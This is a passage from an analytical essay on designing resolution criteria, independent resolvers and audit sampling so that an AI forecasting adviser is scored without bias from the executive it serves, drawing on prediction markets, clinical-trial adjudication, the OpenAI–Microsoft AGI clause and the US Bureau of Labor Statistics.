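To find edge cases, the drafters can invent short scenarios in which the event partly happens and rule on each of them. For example, they can decide whether a three-month extension counts as a renewal, or whether a 12-month contract does if the customer can leave after two months. They will decide these more fairly in the autumn, when the cases are imaginary, than in April, when they involve real customers. Astral Codex Ten mentions a proposal to have language models write the lists, since they can easily produce pages of unlikely cases, though they might also make things up.

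A resolver should be able to apply the grounds for voiding a question without knowing the outcome. If the company wants to void questions about customers who have changed owners, it has to void them whether or not the new owner signed. Even that rule can skew the score if new owners are especially likely to cancel. It is often simpler to keep such questions and let the adviser include the chance of a takeover in its forecast.

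Metaculus allows changes to a question until forecasting opens. After that it strongly discourages them, and if a change is made, its moderators usually add a note to the question and to the comments. A company could be stricter. If someone finds a gap in the criteria after the adviser has given its forecast, a named person other than the principal could fill it, as long as nobody yet knows the result. The adviser could then forecast again under the new wording. Once the result is known, the resolver would have to apply the existing text.

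All of this depends on keeping a copy of the criteria that the principal can read but not edit. Emailing them to the company's outside auditor on the day of the forecast would be enough. Clinical trial registers work in a similar way. Researchers enter their plans in a public, time-stamped record before the trial begins, and ClinicalTrials.gov keeps earlier versions of each entry.

### Will the reorganisation succeed?

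Suppose the chief executive plans to merge her sales and support departments into regional teams on 1 January, mainly to answer customers faster. Last autumn, half of customers waited more than 6 hours for a first reply. She asks the adviser, "Will the reorganisation succeed?" The clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as success, and by what date.

The revised question is "For support requests opened between 1 October and 31 December, will the median time to a first reply written by a member of staff be under 4 hours, with the regional teams still in place on 31 December?" Each of the other rules removes one of the control points described earlier.

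| Before | After | Control point |
|---|---|---|
| "Succeed" could mean anything | A median first reply in under 4 hours, with the teams still in place | Wording the question |
| She asks the regional managers how things are going | The finance department exports the support system's log, and uses the software supplier's copy if the log is damaged | Controlling the evidence |
| She decides whether a near miss counts | Exactly 4 hours is a no. Automatic replies don't count, and a request with no reply by 15 January counts as taking over 4 hours | Judging the borderline case |
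| She rules when things have settled down | Finance exports the log on 15 January, and the resolver rules by 22 January | Choosing when to rule |
| She can decide that it wasn't a fair test | The resolver voids the question only if both copies lack more than 10% of the requests | Voiding |
| She asks only about the reorganisations she is proud of | Every reorganisation that affects more than 50 people gets the same set of questions | Choosing the questions |

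Suppose the median turns out to be 4 hours 20 minutes. Customers used to wait 6 hours, so she could reasonably call that a success if there were no criteria, but under the criteria she has to rule it a failure. An adviser that had given the reorganisation a 35% chance of success then scores 0.12 instead of 0.42.

Because the teams must still be in place, cancelling the reorganisation counts as a failure. If cancellation made the question void, she could cancel the reorganisation in November when the figures looked bad and keep the failure out of the record. For the void rule, finance needs to count the missing requests before anyone calculates the median, because someone who already knew the median might find reasons to count them differently. Finance can do this because the support system numbers its requests.

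The new question is narrower than the one she asked. She may also have hoped to keep experienced staff and lose fewer customers, so the standard set should include a question about each. She still judges whether the three answers add up to success, but that judgement no longer counts toward the adviser's score.

### What fixed criteria leave open

Drafters can't foresee everything. The support team might start using an AI system that writes each reply and has an employee approve it with one click, and the criteria may not settle whether such a reply was "written by a member of staff". Astral Codex Ten observes that the prediction-market companies obsess over their rules and still have disputes, because nobody can describe every possible state of the world in advance.

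Even clear wording can miss the point of the question. The regional teams could answer every request within ten minutes by writing "We're looking into it", and the question would correctly resolve as yes even though customers waited as long as ever for help. An adviser that foresaw this would give a high probability, which would be an honest forecast for the question as worded but bad advice about the reorganisation. The prediction market Polymarket had a similar problem when it asked whether the United States would invade Venezuela. It defined an invasion as a military offensive intended to establish control over any part of the country. In January 2026, US forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, and the US government announced that it would run the country, a claim it later softened. Polymarket still resolved the question as no, which annoyed traders who thought an invasion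 had taken place.

Fixed criteria also shift the principal's influence to the choice of questions. If she can't decide in January whether 4 hours 20 minutes is good enough, she can still set the threshold at 5 hours a year earlier. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a question asked whether a large institution would act on an announced intention within about three months, the answer was almost always no. A pessimistic adviser would score well on such questions, and an optimistic one would score well on questions with easy targets. Using standard questions for every project limits this influence, but someone still has to choose them and set their thresholds.

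### Strict wording or a stated purpose

A company has to decide what the resolver should do when a question's wording and its purpose point to different answers. It can tell the resolver to apply the words even if the result looks silly, or it can write down what the question is for and let the resolver use discretion.

Metaculus asks in its guidelines for strictly worded criteria that leave little room for discretion, so that people don't quarrel afterwards about what happened. Strict wording also lets an outsider check a ruling without guessing what anyone had in mind, and lets the adviser know exactly what it is forecasting. But it occasionally produces absurd rulings. Kalshi, for example, had promised to settle a market on the size of the Oscars audience when a major news source published the figure. The New York Times published a number within minutes of the ceremony, without labelling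 it as preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi kept to the first number, although it was by then known to be wrong.

Discretion would have avoided that result. Polymarket Guide reports that UMA's voters consider how a reasonable person would have understood a question when it opened. If the question is whether someone ate a sandwich, most people would assume that hot dogs don't count, and a sensible drafter wouldn't explicitly exclude them. But the guide also describes the process as inconsistent. The rules for a market on a motor race in Detroit and for one on New York's Democratic mayoral primary both allowed a ruling based on credible news reports. Voters insisted on official confirmation for the race, but the primary resolved on news reports without a dispute.

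The case for strict wording is stronger when grading an adviser than these examples suggest. The adviser sees the wording before it forecasts, so a bad definition makes its forecast less useful but doesn't make honest forecasts score worse. If the chief executive has discretion, honest forecasts do score worse, because she will tend to find that the purpose was met. The objection is therefore mostly to giving her discretion. An independent resolver could use it to refuse credit for replies that say only "We're looking into it".

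A workable compromise is to follow the wording of the criteria where it is clear and use their stated purpose only where it is not. The resolver can also record how they would have ruled on the purpose alone. If the two rulings often differ, the criteria are poorly drafted. If ruling on the purpose nearly always gives the answer the principal wanted, either the criteria were too strict or someone is interpreting the purpose too much in her favor.

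### Mowshowitz's house rules

Some interested resolvers have limited their own discretion. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has published house rules for all the markets he creates on Manifold. He last updated the rules in August 2024 and named one copy as official in case others appeared elsewhere.

His rules come close to the same compromise. When a question is well specified, he accepts a technically correct answer even if that makes things much harder for one side. When it is ambiguous, he chooses the answer that fits its spirit and what traders could reasonably have expected. He tries to resolve each market as yes or no, and voids one only as a last resort. He overrules a data source only on definitive evidence that it is badly wrong.

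The rules about his own stake are more unusual. If a market depends on his subjective judgement, he doesn't trade in it until the minute he resolves it. If he trades in a market he hasn't resolved, he is declaring it fully objective. He then can't change its terms, and he hands any serious dispute to a neutral third party. He may move a question from his own judgement to objective criteria or to Manifold's moderators, but never in the other direction. A chief executive could adopt that last rule immediately. She could then give up the right to rule on a question at any time, but not take it back once she saw how things were going.

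Two of his rules would be dangerous if applied to a single adviser. When nobody can determine the answer, he usually resolves the market to its current price, excluding any manipulation. A company has no market price, and if it used the adviser's own forecast instead, the forecast would match the ruling and the adviser would get a perfect score. He also resolves some markets early when the price is above 95% or below 5%, he agrees with it, and little interesting uncertainty remains. With one adviser, this would reward the adviser simply for making extreme forecasts. A reader of his rules suggested resolving early but reopening the question if the answer turned out to be wrong, which would remove much of the danger.

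Mowshowitz can revise the rules whenever he likes, and promises only to do his best not to change the outcome of markets that already have substantial participation. The main check on him is that traders can read the rules and stay away if he breaks them. He can also avoid having a stake in a market by not betting on it, but the chief executive can't stop caring whether her reorganisation worked.

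### Commitments that nobody enforces

Clinical trials show what happens when people make detailed public commitments and nobody holds them to account. Researchers are supposed to register a trial's outcomes in advance because otherwise they could measure twenty things and report only the three that made the treatment look good. They may still change the outcomes later under the CONSORT reporting standard, provided they declare and explain the change when they publish.

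Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 in five leading medical journals, all listed as CONSORT endorsers. For each of the 67 trials, they compared the published outcomes with the protocol or register entry from before the trial began, and accepted any change that the paper declared. When they found an undeclared change, they sent the journal a short correction letter within its deadline.

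The team found that 58 of the 67 trials needed a letter. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes, the main measures of whether a treatment works, and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes that the researchers hadn't declared as new, an average of more than five per trial.

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, after a median delay of 99 days. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, while the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* put all of theirs online. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received. Only one trial, in the *BMJ*, received a formal correction to its outcomes.

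In reply, *NEJM*'s editors wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". They added that any interested reader could compare a paper with its protocol, which took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. The editors of both *NEJM* and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although the papers they published included unplanned ones. *JAMA*'s editors regarded inaccurate register entries as more a matter for the people who ran the registers. The *Annals* editors wrote of pre-specification that "it is not an altar at which to worship", because researchers sometimes discover that their original plan was a poor one. Plans do sometimes need to change, and CONSORT allows this as long as researchers declare the change.

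The 87% figure counts trials that needed a letter, not trials that reached a wrong conclusion. It treats a missing minor outcome like a missing main one, and the *Annals* editors said they had found nothing in the trials they reviewed that would change their interpretation. The sample also covers only six weeks at five prestigious journals. But the coding seems to have been careful. The team published all its data, and critics who had good reason to look for mistakes led it to two errors in 756 discrepancies. An earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite also gives some reason to suspect that researchers' interests influenced which outcomes were switched. Eight studies in that review examined whether switched outcomes favoured statistically significant results, and they did in half the trials.

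These researchers had a dated public record that they couldn't quietly rewrite, but most of them departed from it without telling their readers. For one trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registers and a protocol. A company should therefore store one official copy of its criteria, and somebody should compare each ruling with it.

The comparison need not take long. Bosse and colleagues' expert took an average of 13 minutes to resolve a question by hand with AI assistance, and Metaculus generally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes. A company whose questions meet that standard could check 100 renewals in about three working days. But the checker needs the power to correct a ruling before it reaches the adviser's training data. Goldacre and colleagues could not make *JAMA* print a letter, and an employee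 who reports to the chief executive may be just as unable to get a ruling corrected.

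## Choosing a resolver the principal does not control

An employee who checks the chief executive's rulings may know her customers well and read the criteria carefully, but the chief executive decides his next pay rise. A stranger has less reason to please her but knows less about the business. A company can hire someone who knows the trade, has no stake in the answer and can see the documents. The UMA voter Scout believed that nobody could offer both knowledge and neutrality, but he was talking about anonymous token holders.

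### Five kinds of resolver

Prediction market designers haven't settled on one kind of resolver. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025) classifies nine notable systems. Three use an arbiter, three rely on votes, and three, including Polymarket, hold a vote only when somebody disputes the proposed answer. A company can also use an outside data source or a panel.

| Resolver | Independence from the principal | Knowledge of the case | Cost and speed | Suitable questions |
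|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside data source | High, if she can't edit or supply the data | Only what the source measures | Cheap, often the same day | Prices, court decisions, response times |
| Single named arbiter | Depends on who appoints and pays the arbiter | Good, with access to the documents | Minutes or hours per question | Routine questions with clear criteria |
| Blinded panel | Higher, because no member decides alone or knows the forecast | Good, if the members know the field | Several people's time, and days or weeks | Borderline cases that need expertise |
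| Panel with appeal | Highest, if she controls neither body | Good, with a second look at disputed cases | Weeks for the cases that somebody appeals | A few rulings with a lot riding on them |
| Vote backed by deposits | High, but voters may have stakes of their own | Limited to public evidence | Days to months, and voters have to lock up money | Public events that people bet on |

An outside data source is the best choice when it measures exactly what was predicted, because nobody has to judge the outcome. But *The Oracle Is Not Enough* points out that automated data feeds can't resolve questions whose rules need interpreting. The support system's log can show whether the median reply took under 4 hours, but a person has to decide whether two friendly customers and a missing module amount to a launch. A data source also stops being independent if the principal's staff enter the data.

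One arbiter is enough for most routine questions. The expert in Bosse and colleagues' study averaged 13 minutes per question. At that rate, one person could rule on all 100 renewals in about 22 hours, while a panel of three would need 65 hours in total. The panel would make fewer random mistakes. If each member is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But a panel doesn't correct a bias that all its members share, so three account managers from the sales department might be no better than one.

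A company can also have one arbiter rule on all the renewals and pass the 20 least clear to a panel of three, which takes about 35 hours in total. The arbiter should choose those 20, because the chief executive might pick the ones where she disliked the ruling.

Appeals are worth the trouble when a single ruling matters a great deal, but someone has to want to appeal. The adviser has no losing bettors to appeal on its behalf, so the company would have to give that right to someone else, such as the adviser's developers.

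Votes backed by deposits rarely suit a company's own questions, because the company can't show its customers' contracts to anonymous voters. They are still worth studying, since their designers have worked out how large a penalty has to be to deter a resolver with a stake in the outcome from ruling dishonestly.

### Committees that don't know the treatment

Many clinical trials can't hide the treatment from the doctors who give it. Some of them appoint an *adjudication committee*, a group of specialists who rule on what happened to each patient without knowing which treatment the patient received. *Impact of renin-angiotensin system inhibitors continuation versus discontinuation on outcome* describes the plan for one such trial, in which some patients stop taking certain blood-pressure drugs before major surgery and others continue. The procedure has four steps:

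1. The patient's anaesthetist or surgeon, who knows which group the patient is in, diagnoses any complication.
2. The trial's staff give the clinical data to the committee without revealing the group.
3. The committee reviews every event. Its members are heart, nerve and kidney specialists and anaesthetists who are not investigators in the trial.
4. The committee's verdict decides whether the event counts as an outcome.

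A company's panel would get the contract and correspondence for each customer, but not the forecast, the chief executive's own view or any summary written by the adviser. The panel's members could still easily guess which answer she wants, because any business hopes to keep its customers, so they also need to have no stake in the answer.

Evidence from trials can raise doubts about whether these committees are worth the money. *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process* examines ADVANCE, a trial with 11,140 diabetic patients at 215 sites. Local doctors reported at least one of the trial's main outcomes, such as a stroke or new kidney disease, in 2,443 patients. The committee confirmed these outcomes in 2,077 patients, or 85%, and found another 48 events by screening the trial's database. Yet the estimated benefit of the blood-pressure treatment hardly changed, with an 8% reduction in risk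 based on the local doctors' reports and 9% based on the committee's decisions.

*Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* likewise found little difference in POINT, a trial of 4,881 patients with minor strokes or brief stroke-like attacks. It concludes that a committee may add nothing useful when a trial hides the treatment well and trains its local assessors.

These results are less reassuring for grading an adviser, because an adviser's score has no comparison group to cancel out such errors. An adviser trained on the ADVANCE doctors' reports would learn that about 22% of patients had one of the outcomes, compared with about 19% if it were trained on the committee's verdicts.

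The chief executive also knows the forecast and cares about the answer, unlike the assessors in a well-blinded trial. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* suggests that adjudication committees may be more worthwhile where local assessors know the treatment. One earlier review found signs of this, but another, covering 15 trials, found none.

A committee can correct only the cases it sees. The stroke review describes three approaches, in which the committee sees only the events that local doctors report, those events plus a further selection, or every patient. A committee that sees only reported events can reject a false report but can't find an event that nobody reported. If the chief executive's panel saw only her yes rulings, it could catch the failures she had counted as renewals. It would miss failures on questions she had voided or left open, so it should work from the full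 list of questions.

The committee also needs complete records. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* warns that committees can fail to confirm real events because paperwork is missing. The standard of proof can also affect a trial's result. In PARAGON-HF, a heart-failure trial, the result was borderline with the committee's verdicts but nominally positive with the local doctors' reports. It was also nominally positive when experts judged the cases again under less strict criteria.

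Suppose the chief executive's panel rejected 10% of real renewals for lack of paperwork and made no other mistakes. The best-scoring forecast for a customer with a 40% chance of renewing would then be 36%. That is much closer to 40% than the 60% the AI would learn to predict from her rulings, and the company could correct most of the remaining error by having finance supply the contracts.

### Paying arbiters who have a stake

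Sometimes the only people who know enough to rule also have something to gain. Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, designed a market whose arbiters may hold bets, and where nobody can tell which of them do. It works like this:

1. Traders buy and sell shares, paying a fee whenever they take on a new bet.
2. After trading stops, each arbiter looks into what happened and reports yes or no without seeing the other reports.
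3. The market pairs each arbiter at random with another. It pays the arbiter out of the fees if the two reports match, and nothing if they differ.
4. Each share pays the fraction of arbiters who said yes. If four out of five did, a share pays 80 cents.

The last step limits how much one dishonest arbiter can change the payout. In an ordinary market, a single vote can decide whether every share pays $1 or nothing. With five arbiters and fractional payouts, one vote changes a share's value by only 20 cents.

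The scheme pays arbiters for matching each other, and it builds on an earlier method that pays more for a match on the less expected answer. This discourages the kind of herding that UMA's fines for voting with the minority invite. If the closing price implies that 89% of arbiters will say yes, two arbiters who agree on no get 0.89k each, while two who agree on yes get 0.11k each, where k sets the size of the payments. An arbiter who finds good evidence for no therefore has a reason to report it, even though most people expected a yes.

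Freeman and colleagues noticed that this method can leave some arbiters with almost no reason to be honest. They imagine a market on whether the Democratic presidential candidate is ahead in the polls. One arbiter in ten reads only conservative news and always reports no, and another one in ten reads only liberal news and always reports yes. An arbiter who finds the Democrat ahead can expect at most 90% of the others to report yes. The price already implied 89%, so honesty earns him only 0.01k more than lying, and even a small bet on no could make lying more profitable. If he had found the Democrat behind, he might have expected only 10% of the others to report yes, and honesty would have earned him 0.79k more than lying.

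Their solution is to replace the 89% with 50%, the midpoint between the two expectations an arbiter could have after checking (90% and 10%). The arbiter then earns an extra 0.4k for honesty, whichever answer he finds. In general, the extra is kδ/2, where δ is the difference between the two expectations, here 0.8.

If the arbiter holds n shares and there are m arbiters in total, lying gains him n/m dollars on his shares. Honesty is his best choice as long as the other arbiters are honest and

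k ≥ 2n/(mδ).

For example, an arbiter with 100 Yes shares in a market with five arbiters could gain $20 by lying. If δ is 0.8, k must be at least $50, so an arbiter whose report matches gets $25. On a vaguer question, an arbiter whose evidence points to yes might expect 60% of the others to report yes, while one whose evidence points to no might expect 40% to. δ is the difference, 0.2, so k must be at least $200, and each match costs the market $100. Vague questions are therefore more expensive to resolve honestly. Freeman and colleagues contrast a question about who will win a basketball final, where δ is close to 1, with one about whether a candidate will lie in a debate.

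The scheme also needs a limit on each arbiter's bets, since no fixed payment can outweigh an unlimited stake. Freeman and colleagues calculate that a fee of about 4% would be enough for a very clear question if no arbiter spent more than 0.1% of the money in the market. This assumes the worst case, in which an arbiter buys all his shares at the lowest possible price. If each person could trade only once, a fee below 5% would be enough for an arbiter who contributed 2% of the money. Adding arbiters doesn't reduce the total cost of keeping them honest, because each has less influence but also gets a smaller payment.

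A company could adapt the scheme for department heads who know the customers but whose bonuses depend on renewals. It would pay them for matching reports and record the fraction who said yes. The Brier score also works with fractions, and the adviser would do best by forecasting the fraction it expected.

But Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that arbiters may earn more by all giving the same answer regardless of the evidence. In the example with δ at 0.8, an honest arbiter expects 0.45k, because honest reports match 90% of the time. If everyone always says yes, all the reports match and each arbiter gets 0.5k. Department heads might coordinate more easily than strangers because they already know which answer the chief executive wants. To set k, the company would also have to estimate the monetary value of each person's stake, which is possible for a bonus but hardly for a career.

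### Deposits and a second tier of review

*The Oracle Is Not Enough*, by researchers at Yale, Duke and Runlet Labs, proposes making resolvers pay for wrong rulings. Their system would replace UMA's and has five steps:

1. As in UMA's procedure, somebody proposes an answer with a bond, and the market pays out if nobody challenges it.
2. If somebody does, the system estimates the most that anyone could gain from a wrong ruling, based on the money still riding on the question.
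3. Voters commit deposits. The vote goes ahead only if anyone who could control it would have at least that much to lose.
4. The voters check the evidence and vote. The market pays out at once, but the deposits behind the winning answer stay locked for a review period.
5. During that period, anyone who puts down a bond can appeal to a trusted reviewer. Voters who were clearly wrong lose their deposits and their pay, and the money compensates the traders they harmed.

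Suppose a wrong ruling could earn someone $65,000, and controlling the vote takes 65% of the deposits, which is UMA's threshold. Voters then have to deposit at least $65,000 / 0.65 = $100,000 in total, so that anyone who controls the vote has at least $65,000 at risk and can't profit by cheating. The system also has to avoid counting the same money twice. A $1,000 deposit could cover either of two questions that each need $600, but not both.

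Voters need pay as well as penalties, because checking evidence takes time. The researchers simulated the cost using 3,029 disputed Polymarket questions and the real holdings of UMA's voters. They assumed that checking a question costs each voter $1 on average, or about five minutes' work at $12 an hour. They excluded 24 questions because the possible gain was too large for all the voters' deposits together to cover. For 99% of the remaining questions, a total payment of about $120 or less attracted enough deposits. If checking took 20 minutes, the figure was about $480, which is less than the $750 bond that UMA typically requires for a proposal.

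These figures are encouraging, but nobody has tried the system with real voters. The model assumes that every voter who takes part checks the evidence and learns the right answer, so it doesn't account for voters who collect the pay without reading anything. It also assumes that somebody appeals every manipulated ruling and that the reviewer gets it right. Most importantly, the question must have one correct answer, so the researchers say their model doesn't cover the disputes over Zelensky's suit and Strategy's bitcoin. Their proposal fits the Ukrainian minerals market better.

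Reversing a ruling on appeal can take a long time. *Augur* (2015) describes a system in which a named reporter has 24 hours to rule on a market. Anyone who disagrees has to raise a larger deposit with each round, and the later rounds last up to a week. If the dispute grows large enough, the platform splits into rival versions, one for each possible answer, and users have up to 60 days to choose between them. Disputes about all other unsettled markets are on hold in the meantime.

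In the Yale and Duke proposal, the reviewer punishes voters but doesn't reverse the payout, because traders want to use their money right away. A company has no such reason to let a wrong ruling stand. It can keep each ruling out of the training data until the appeal period ends, and correct any that the reviewer overturns. The deposits would be harder to copy. The chief executive's possible gain is her reputation with the board, and nobody can calculate a deposit to match that, so the company has to rely more on the reviewer's independence.

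### How a resolver loses independence

If the company hires an outside accountant to rule on its renewals, the chief executive can still influence the rulings in four ways without asking for a particular answer.

The principal may control who is appointed as resolver. If some candidates would count 5% of failures as renewals and others 35%, she can get roughly the rulings she would have made herself by choosing the most lenient, even if he is entirely sincere. The board could choose the resolver instead, or draw a name from an approved list after the deadline has passed. Freeman and colleagues likewise want the market to assign its arbiters only after trading closes, so that nobody can target a particular question in advance.

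The principal may control the resolver's pay. An accountant whose contract she renews every year has a reason to keep her happy, even if his fee is the same for a yes and a no. She can also cut his hours. If he has three minutes per question instead of 13, he may have to rely on her summary of the case. Paying him a fixed fee from the board's budget for a set number of hours would address both problems.

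The principal's power to dismiss the resolver can affect his rulings even if she never uses it. An accountant who has recorded fifteen failed predictions in a row may wonder whether he should be so strict about the sixteenth. The company can give him a fixed term and let only the board remove him, with written reasons.

Finally, she may control the evidence. An honest arbiter can still be wrong if he sees only the files she sends him, so he needs the right to get contracts from finance and to ask customers directly. Replacing him with an AI resolver that she has trained or instructed would not make the rulings independent, because she could influence all of them through the training or instructions.

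### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and in 2019 it agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which was investing in the company. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that for years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI would decide whether it had, so it could free itself from obligations to Microsoft by declaring success.

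OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Even someone who could see the future would have to ask which work counts and how much better the systems must be. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI used a financial test instead, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

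This test measures something different, even though it sounds more precise. A company could make enormous profits from systems that can do only a few kinds of work. It also leaves room for judgement, because the reported test was whether the systems *could* generate the profits. OpenAI might therefore have claimed to meet it long before the profits appeared in its accounts.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The agreement also made less depend on the panel's ruling. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Revenue sharing would continue until the panel verified AGI.

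The panel could stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early. But under the announced procedure it acted only after OpenAI made a declaration, so it offered no obvious remedy if OpenAI delayed one. A chief executive who decides which rulings reach the reviewer could avoid review in a similar way. The announcement also left out who would appoint the panel, who would pay it and what evidence it would see.

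In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their definition of AGI and their procedure for recognising it had not changed. Two months later, they agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft kept a licence until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer has any effect, and notes that The Verge concluded the same.

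Dates and a cap on payments are much easier to check than whether AGI has been achieved. A company can similarly lower the chief executive's stake in the rulings by not tying her bonus to them. It can't remove the rulings, because then the adviser would have nothing to learn from.

### The US Bureau of Labor Statistics

People judge the US president partly on the economy, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes many of the figures they use. The BLS is part of the Department of Labor but is supposed to work independently of politics. Its commissioner serves a four-year term and needs the Senate's approval. According to NDTV Profit's *Trump Picks BLS Economist Brett Matsumoto To Head Agency*, the commissioner is the only political appointee among a staff of roughly 2,000.

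On 1 August 2025, the bureau reported that the economy had added just over 70,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier figures for May and June by a total of 258,000. The revision was large, but the bureau routinely revises its figures as more survey responses arrive (CBS News, *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*). Hours later, President Donald Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and accused her of having "faked the Jobs Numbers". She was one year into her term (AFP, *Trump names White House advisor Brett as replacement*, 2026). *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) states that the administration has never presented any evidence of manipulation or incompetence at the bureau.

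Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, to replace her. Private economists were already worried about whether they could trust the bureau's figures, and some Republicans opposed Antoni. The White House withdrew his nomination in September 2025. Trump then nominated Brett Matsumoto, a career economist who had joined the bureau in 2015 and was working at the White House. The Senate approved him by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026, a year after the dismissal (Mutikani 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*).

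The bureau has continued to publish bad news. Hours before Matsumoto's approval, it announced its largest downward revisions since those before McEntarfer's dismissal. REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* describes another weak report, for November 2026. Economists had expected about 86,000 new jobs that month. The bureau also cut its September and October figures by a total of 78,000.

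This is decent evidence that the dismissal didn't lead the bureau to inflate its figures. One likely reason is that many people produce the figures and the commissioner can't easily change them alone. Matsumoto told senators that career staff would approve any change to the data or methods, and that the bureau would announce it in advance and publish the supporting research. A company with a single accountant has much less protection, because whoever replaces that accountant makes every ruling.

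A government can also weaken its statisticians without firing anyone, by cutting their budget or their access to evidence. Mint's *US jobs report* (2026), an opinion article, says that the bureau's funding has fallen by well over 20% since 2010 after inflation, and that its surveys have become less precise as samples shrink. Mutikani reports that more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. During a 43-day government shutdown in 2025, the bureau couldn't collect the data for October's unemployment rate, so it failed to publish a monthly rate for the first time in its history. Funding has been short under administrations of both parties, and the shortage can damage the evidence even if nobody intends a particular result.

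The protections for other staff have weakened too. The administration had already disbanded outside boards that advised the bureau and the Commerce Department on economic data, and it plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees. Erica Groshen, who ran the bureau from 2013 to 2017, fears that statisticians will be among them. The Platypus Economics newsletter *The Rules Changed. The Numbers Didn’t* reports that in August 2026 the Commerce Department dropped its rules against political interference in statistics, but that there is no evidence so far of fake economic figures.

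People who use the figures can lose trust in them even if nobody changes a number. Bloom and colleagues, who include Groshen, compared a newspaper-based index of economic policy uncertainty in the weeks before and after McEntarfer's dismissal. They estimate that the rise in uncertainty implied about $20 billion in lost output, compared with the bureau's annual budget of $704 million. The estimate is rough and has not yet been peer reviewed. The weak jobs report came out on the same day as the dismissal, so their effects are hard to separate.

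Trump next complained about a revision to GDP growth. On 29 October 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that the economy had grown at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter. On 25 November, three weeks after his party lost control of both houses of Congress, the bureau raised the figure to 4.3%. WPXI's *Trump calls the pre-election GDP figures 'fake' and demands an investigation* reports that he called the error "massive, and purposeful". He offered no evidence. *Trump demands probe of GDP data released before midterms* (2026) notes that the first estimate relies on incomplete data, and that estimates made 90 days later have differed from it by an average of 0.52 percentage points this century. Revisions of nearly a point or more have happened at least four times in 25 years.

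The bureau publishes its revisions on dates it sets in advance, without regard to elections. If it changed those dates whenever a president wanted good news sooner, outsiders would find it harder to tell a routine revision from a political favour. A company's resolver needs a date set in advance for the same reason. If the criteria require a ruling by 22 January, the chief executive can't press him to announce a success before her December board meeting or to hold back a failure until after her contract is renewed.

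## Scoring the adviser and checking the principal's rulings for bias

An outside accountant, appointed and paid by the board, would need about 217 hours to rule on 1,000 renewals at 13 minutes each. Few companies would pay for that, but many could afford 100 rulings. Those 100 rulings can remove all or almost none of the chief executive's bias from the adviser's score, depending on what the company does with the other 900 renewals.

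### Scoring only the audited questions

Suppose each of the 1,000 customers has a 40% chance of renewing, and the chief executive rules on all of them as leniently as before. The best forecast of her rulings is then 60.2%. The company picks 100 questions at random, and the accountant rules on those from the signed contracts. Assume he makes no mistakes.

The obvious plan is to replace her rulings with his on the 100 audited questions and score the adviser on all 1,000. When the adviser makes a forecast, there is then a 90% chance that her ruling will count and a 10% chance that his will. The probability of a yes is

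0.9 × 0.602 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.582,

so the best forecast is still about 58%. Auditing a tenth of the questions removes only a tenth of the bias. The accountant would have to rule on three-quarters of them to bring the best forecast down to 45%.

The company could instead score the adviser on the 100 audited questions and ignore the rest. If *f* is the forecast, the expected penalty on each question is

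0.1 × [(f − 0.4)² + 0.24],

where 0.1 is the chance of an audit and the part in brackets is the expected Brier score if one takes place. The penalty is smallest when *f* is 0.4, so the adviser does best by telling the truth. The chief executive's rulings don't appear in the formula, so it doesn't matter how lenient she is.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved a similar result for students who grade one another's essays. A teaching assistant marks a few essays chosen at random. The students earn a reward for agreeing with those marks and a fixed reward for grading the rest. If the checks are frequent enough, honest grading is each student's best strategy, whatever the others do. The assistant's marks, like the accountant's rulings, may contain random errors but mustn't be biased. If the accountant counted 5% of failures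 as renewals, the best forecast would be 43%.

How often the assistant needs to check grades depends on how much effort careful grading takes. Suppose reading an essay properly takes effort that a student values at 1 point, and a careful grade earns 5 points more than a guess when the assistant checks it. The assistant then has to check at least one essay in five. Gao and colleagues also considered rewarding students for agreeing with one another on the unchecked essays. In the schemes they examined, this never reduced the number of checks needed, because students could all base their grades on something easy to see, such as an essay's length.

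### The price of a smaller sample

Scoring only the audited questions leaves the company with a tenth of the data. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so it is about three times as large with 100 questions as with 1,000.

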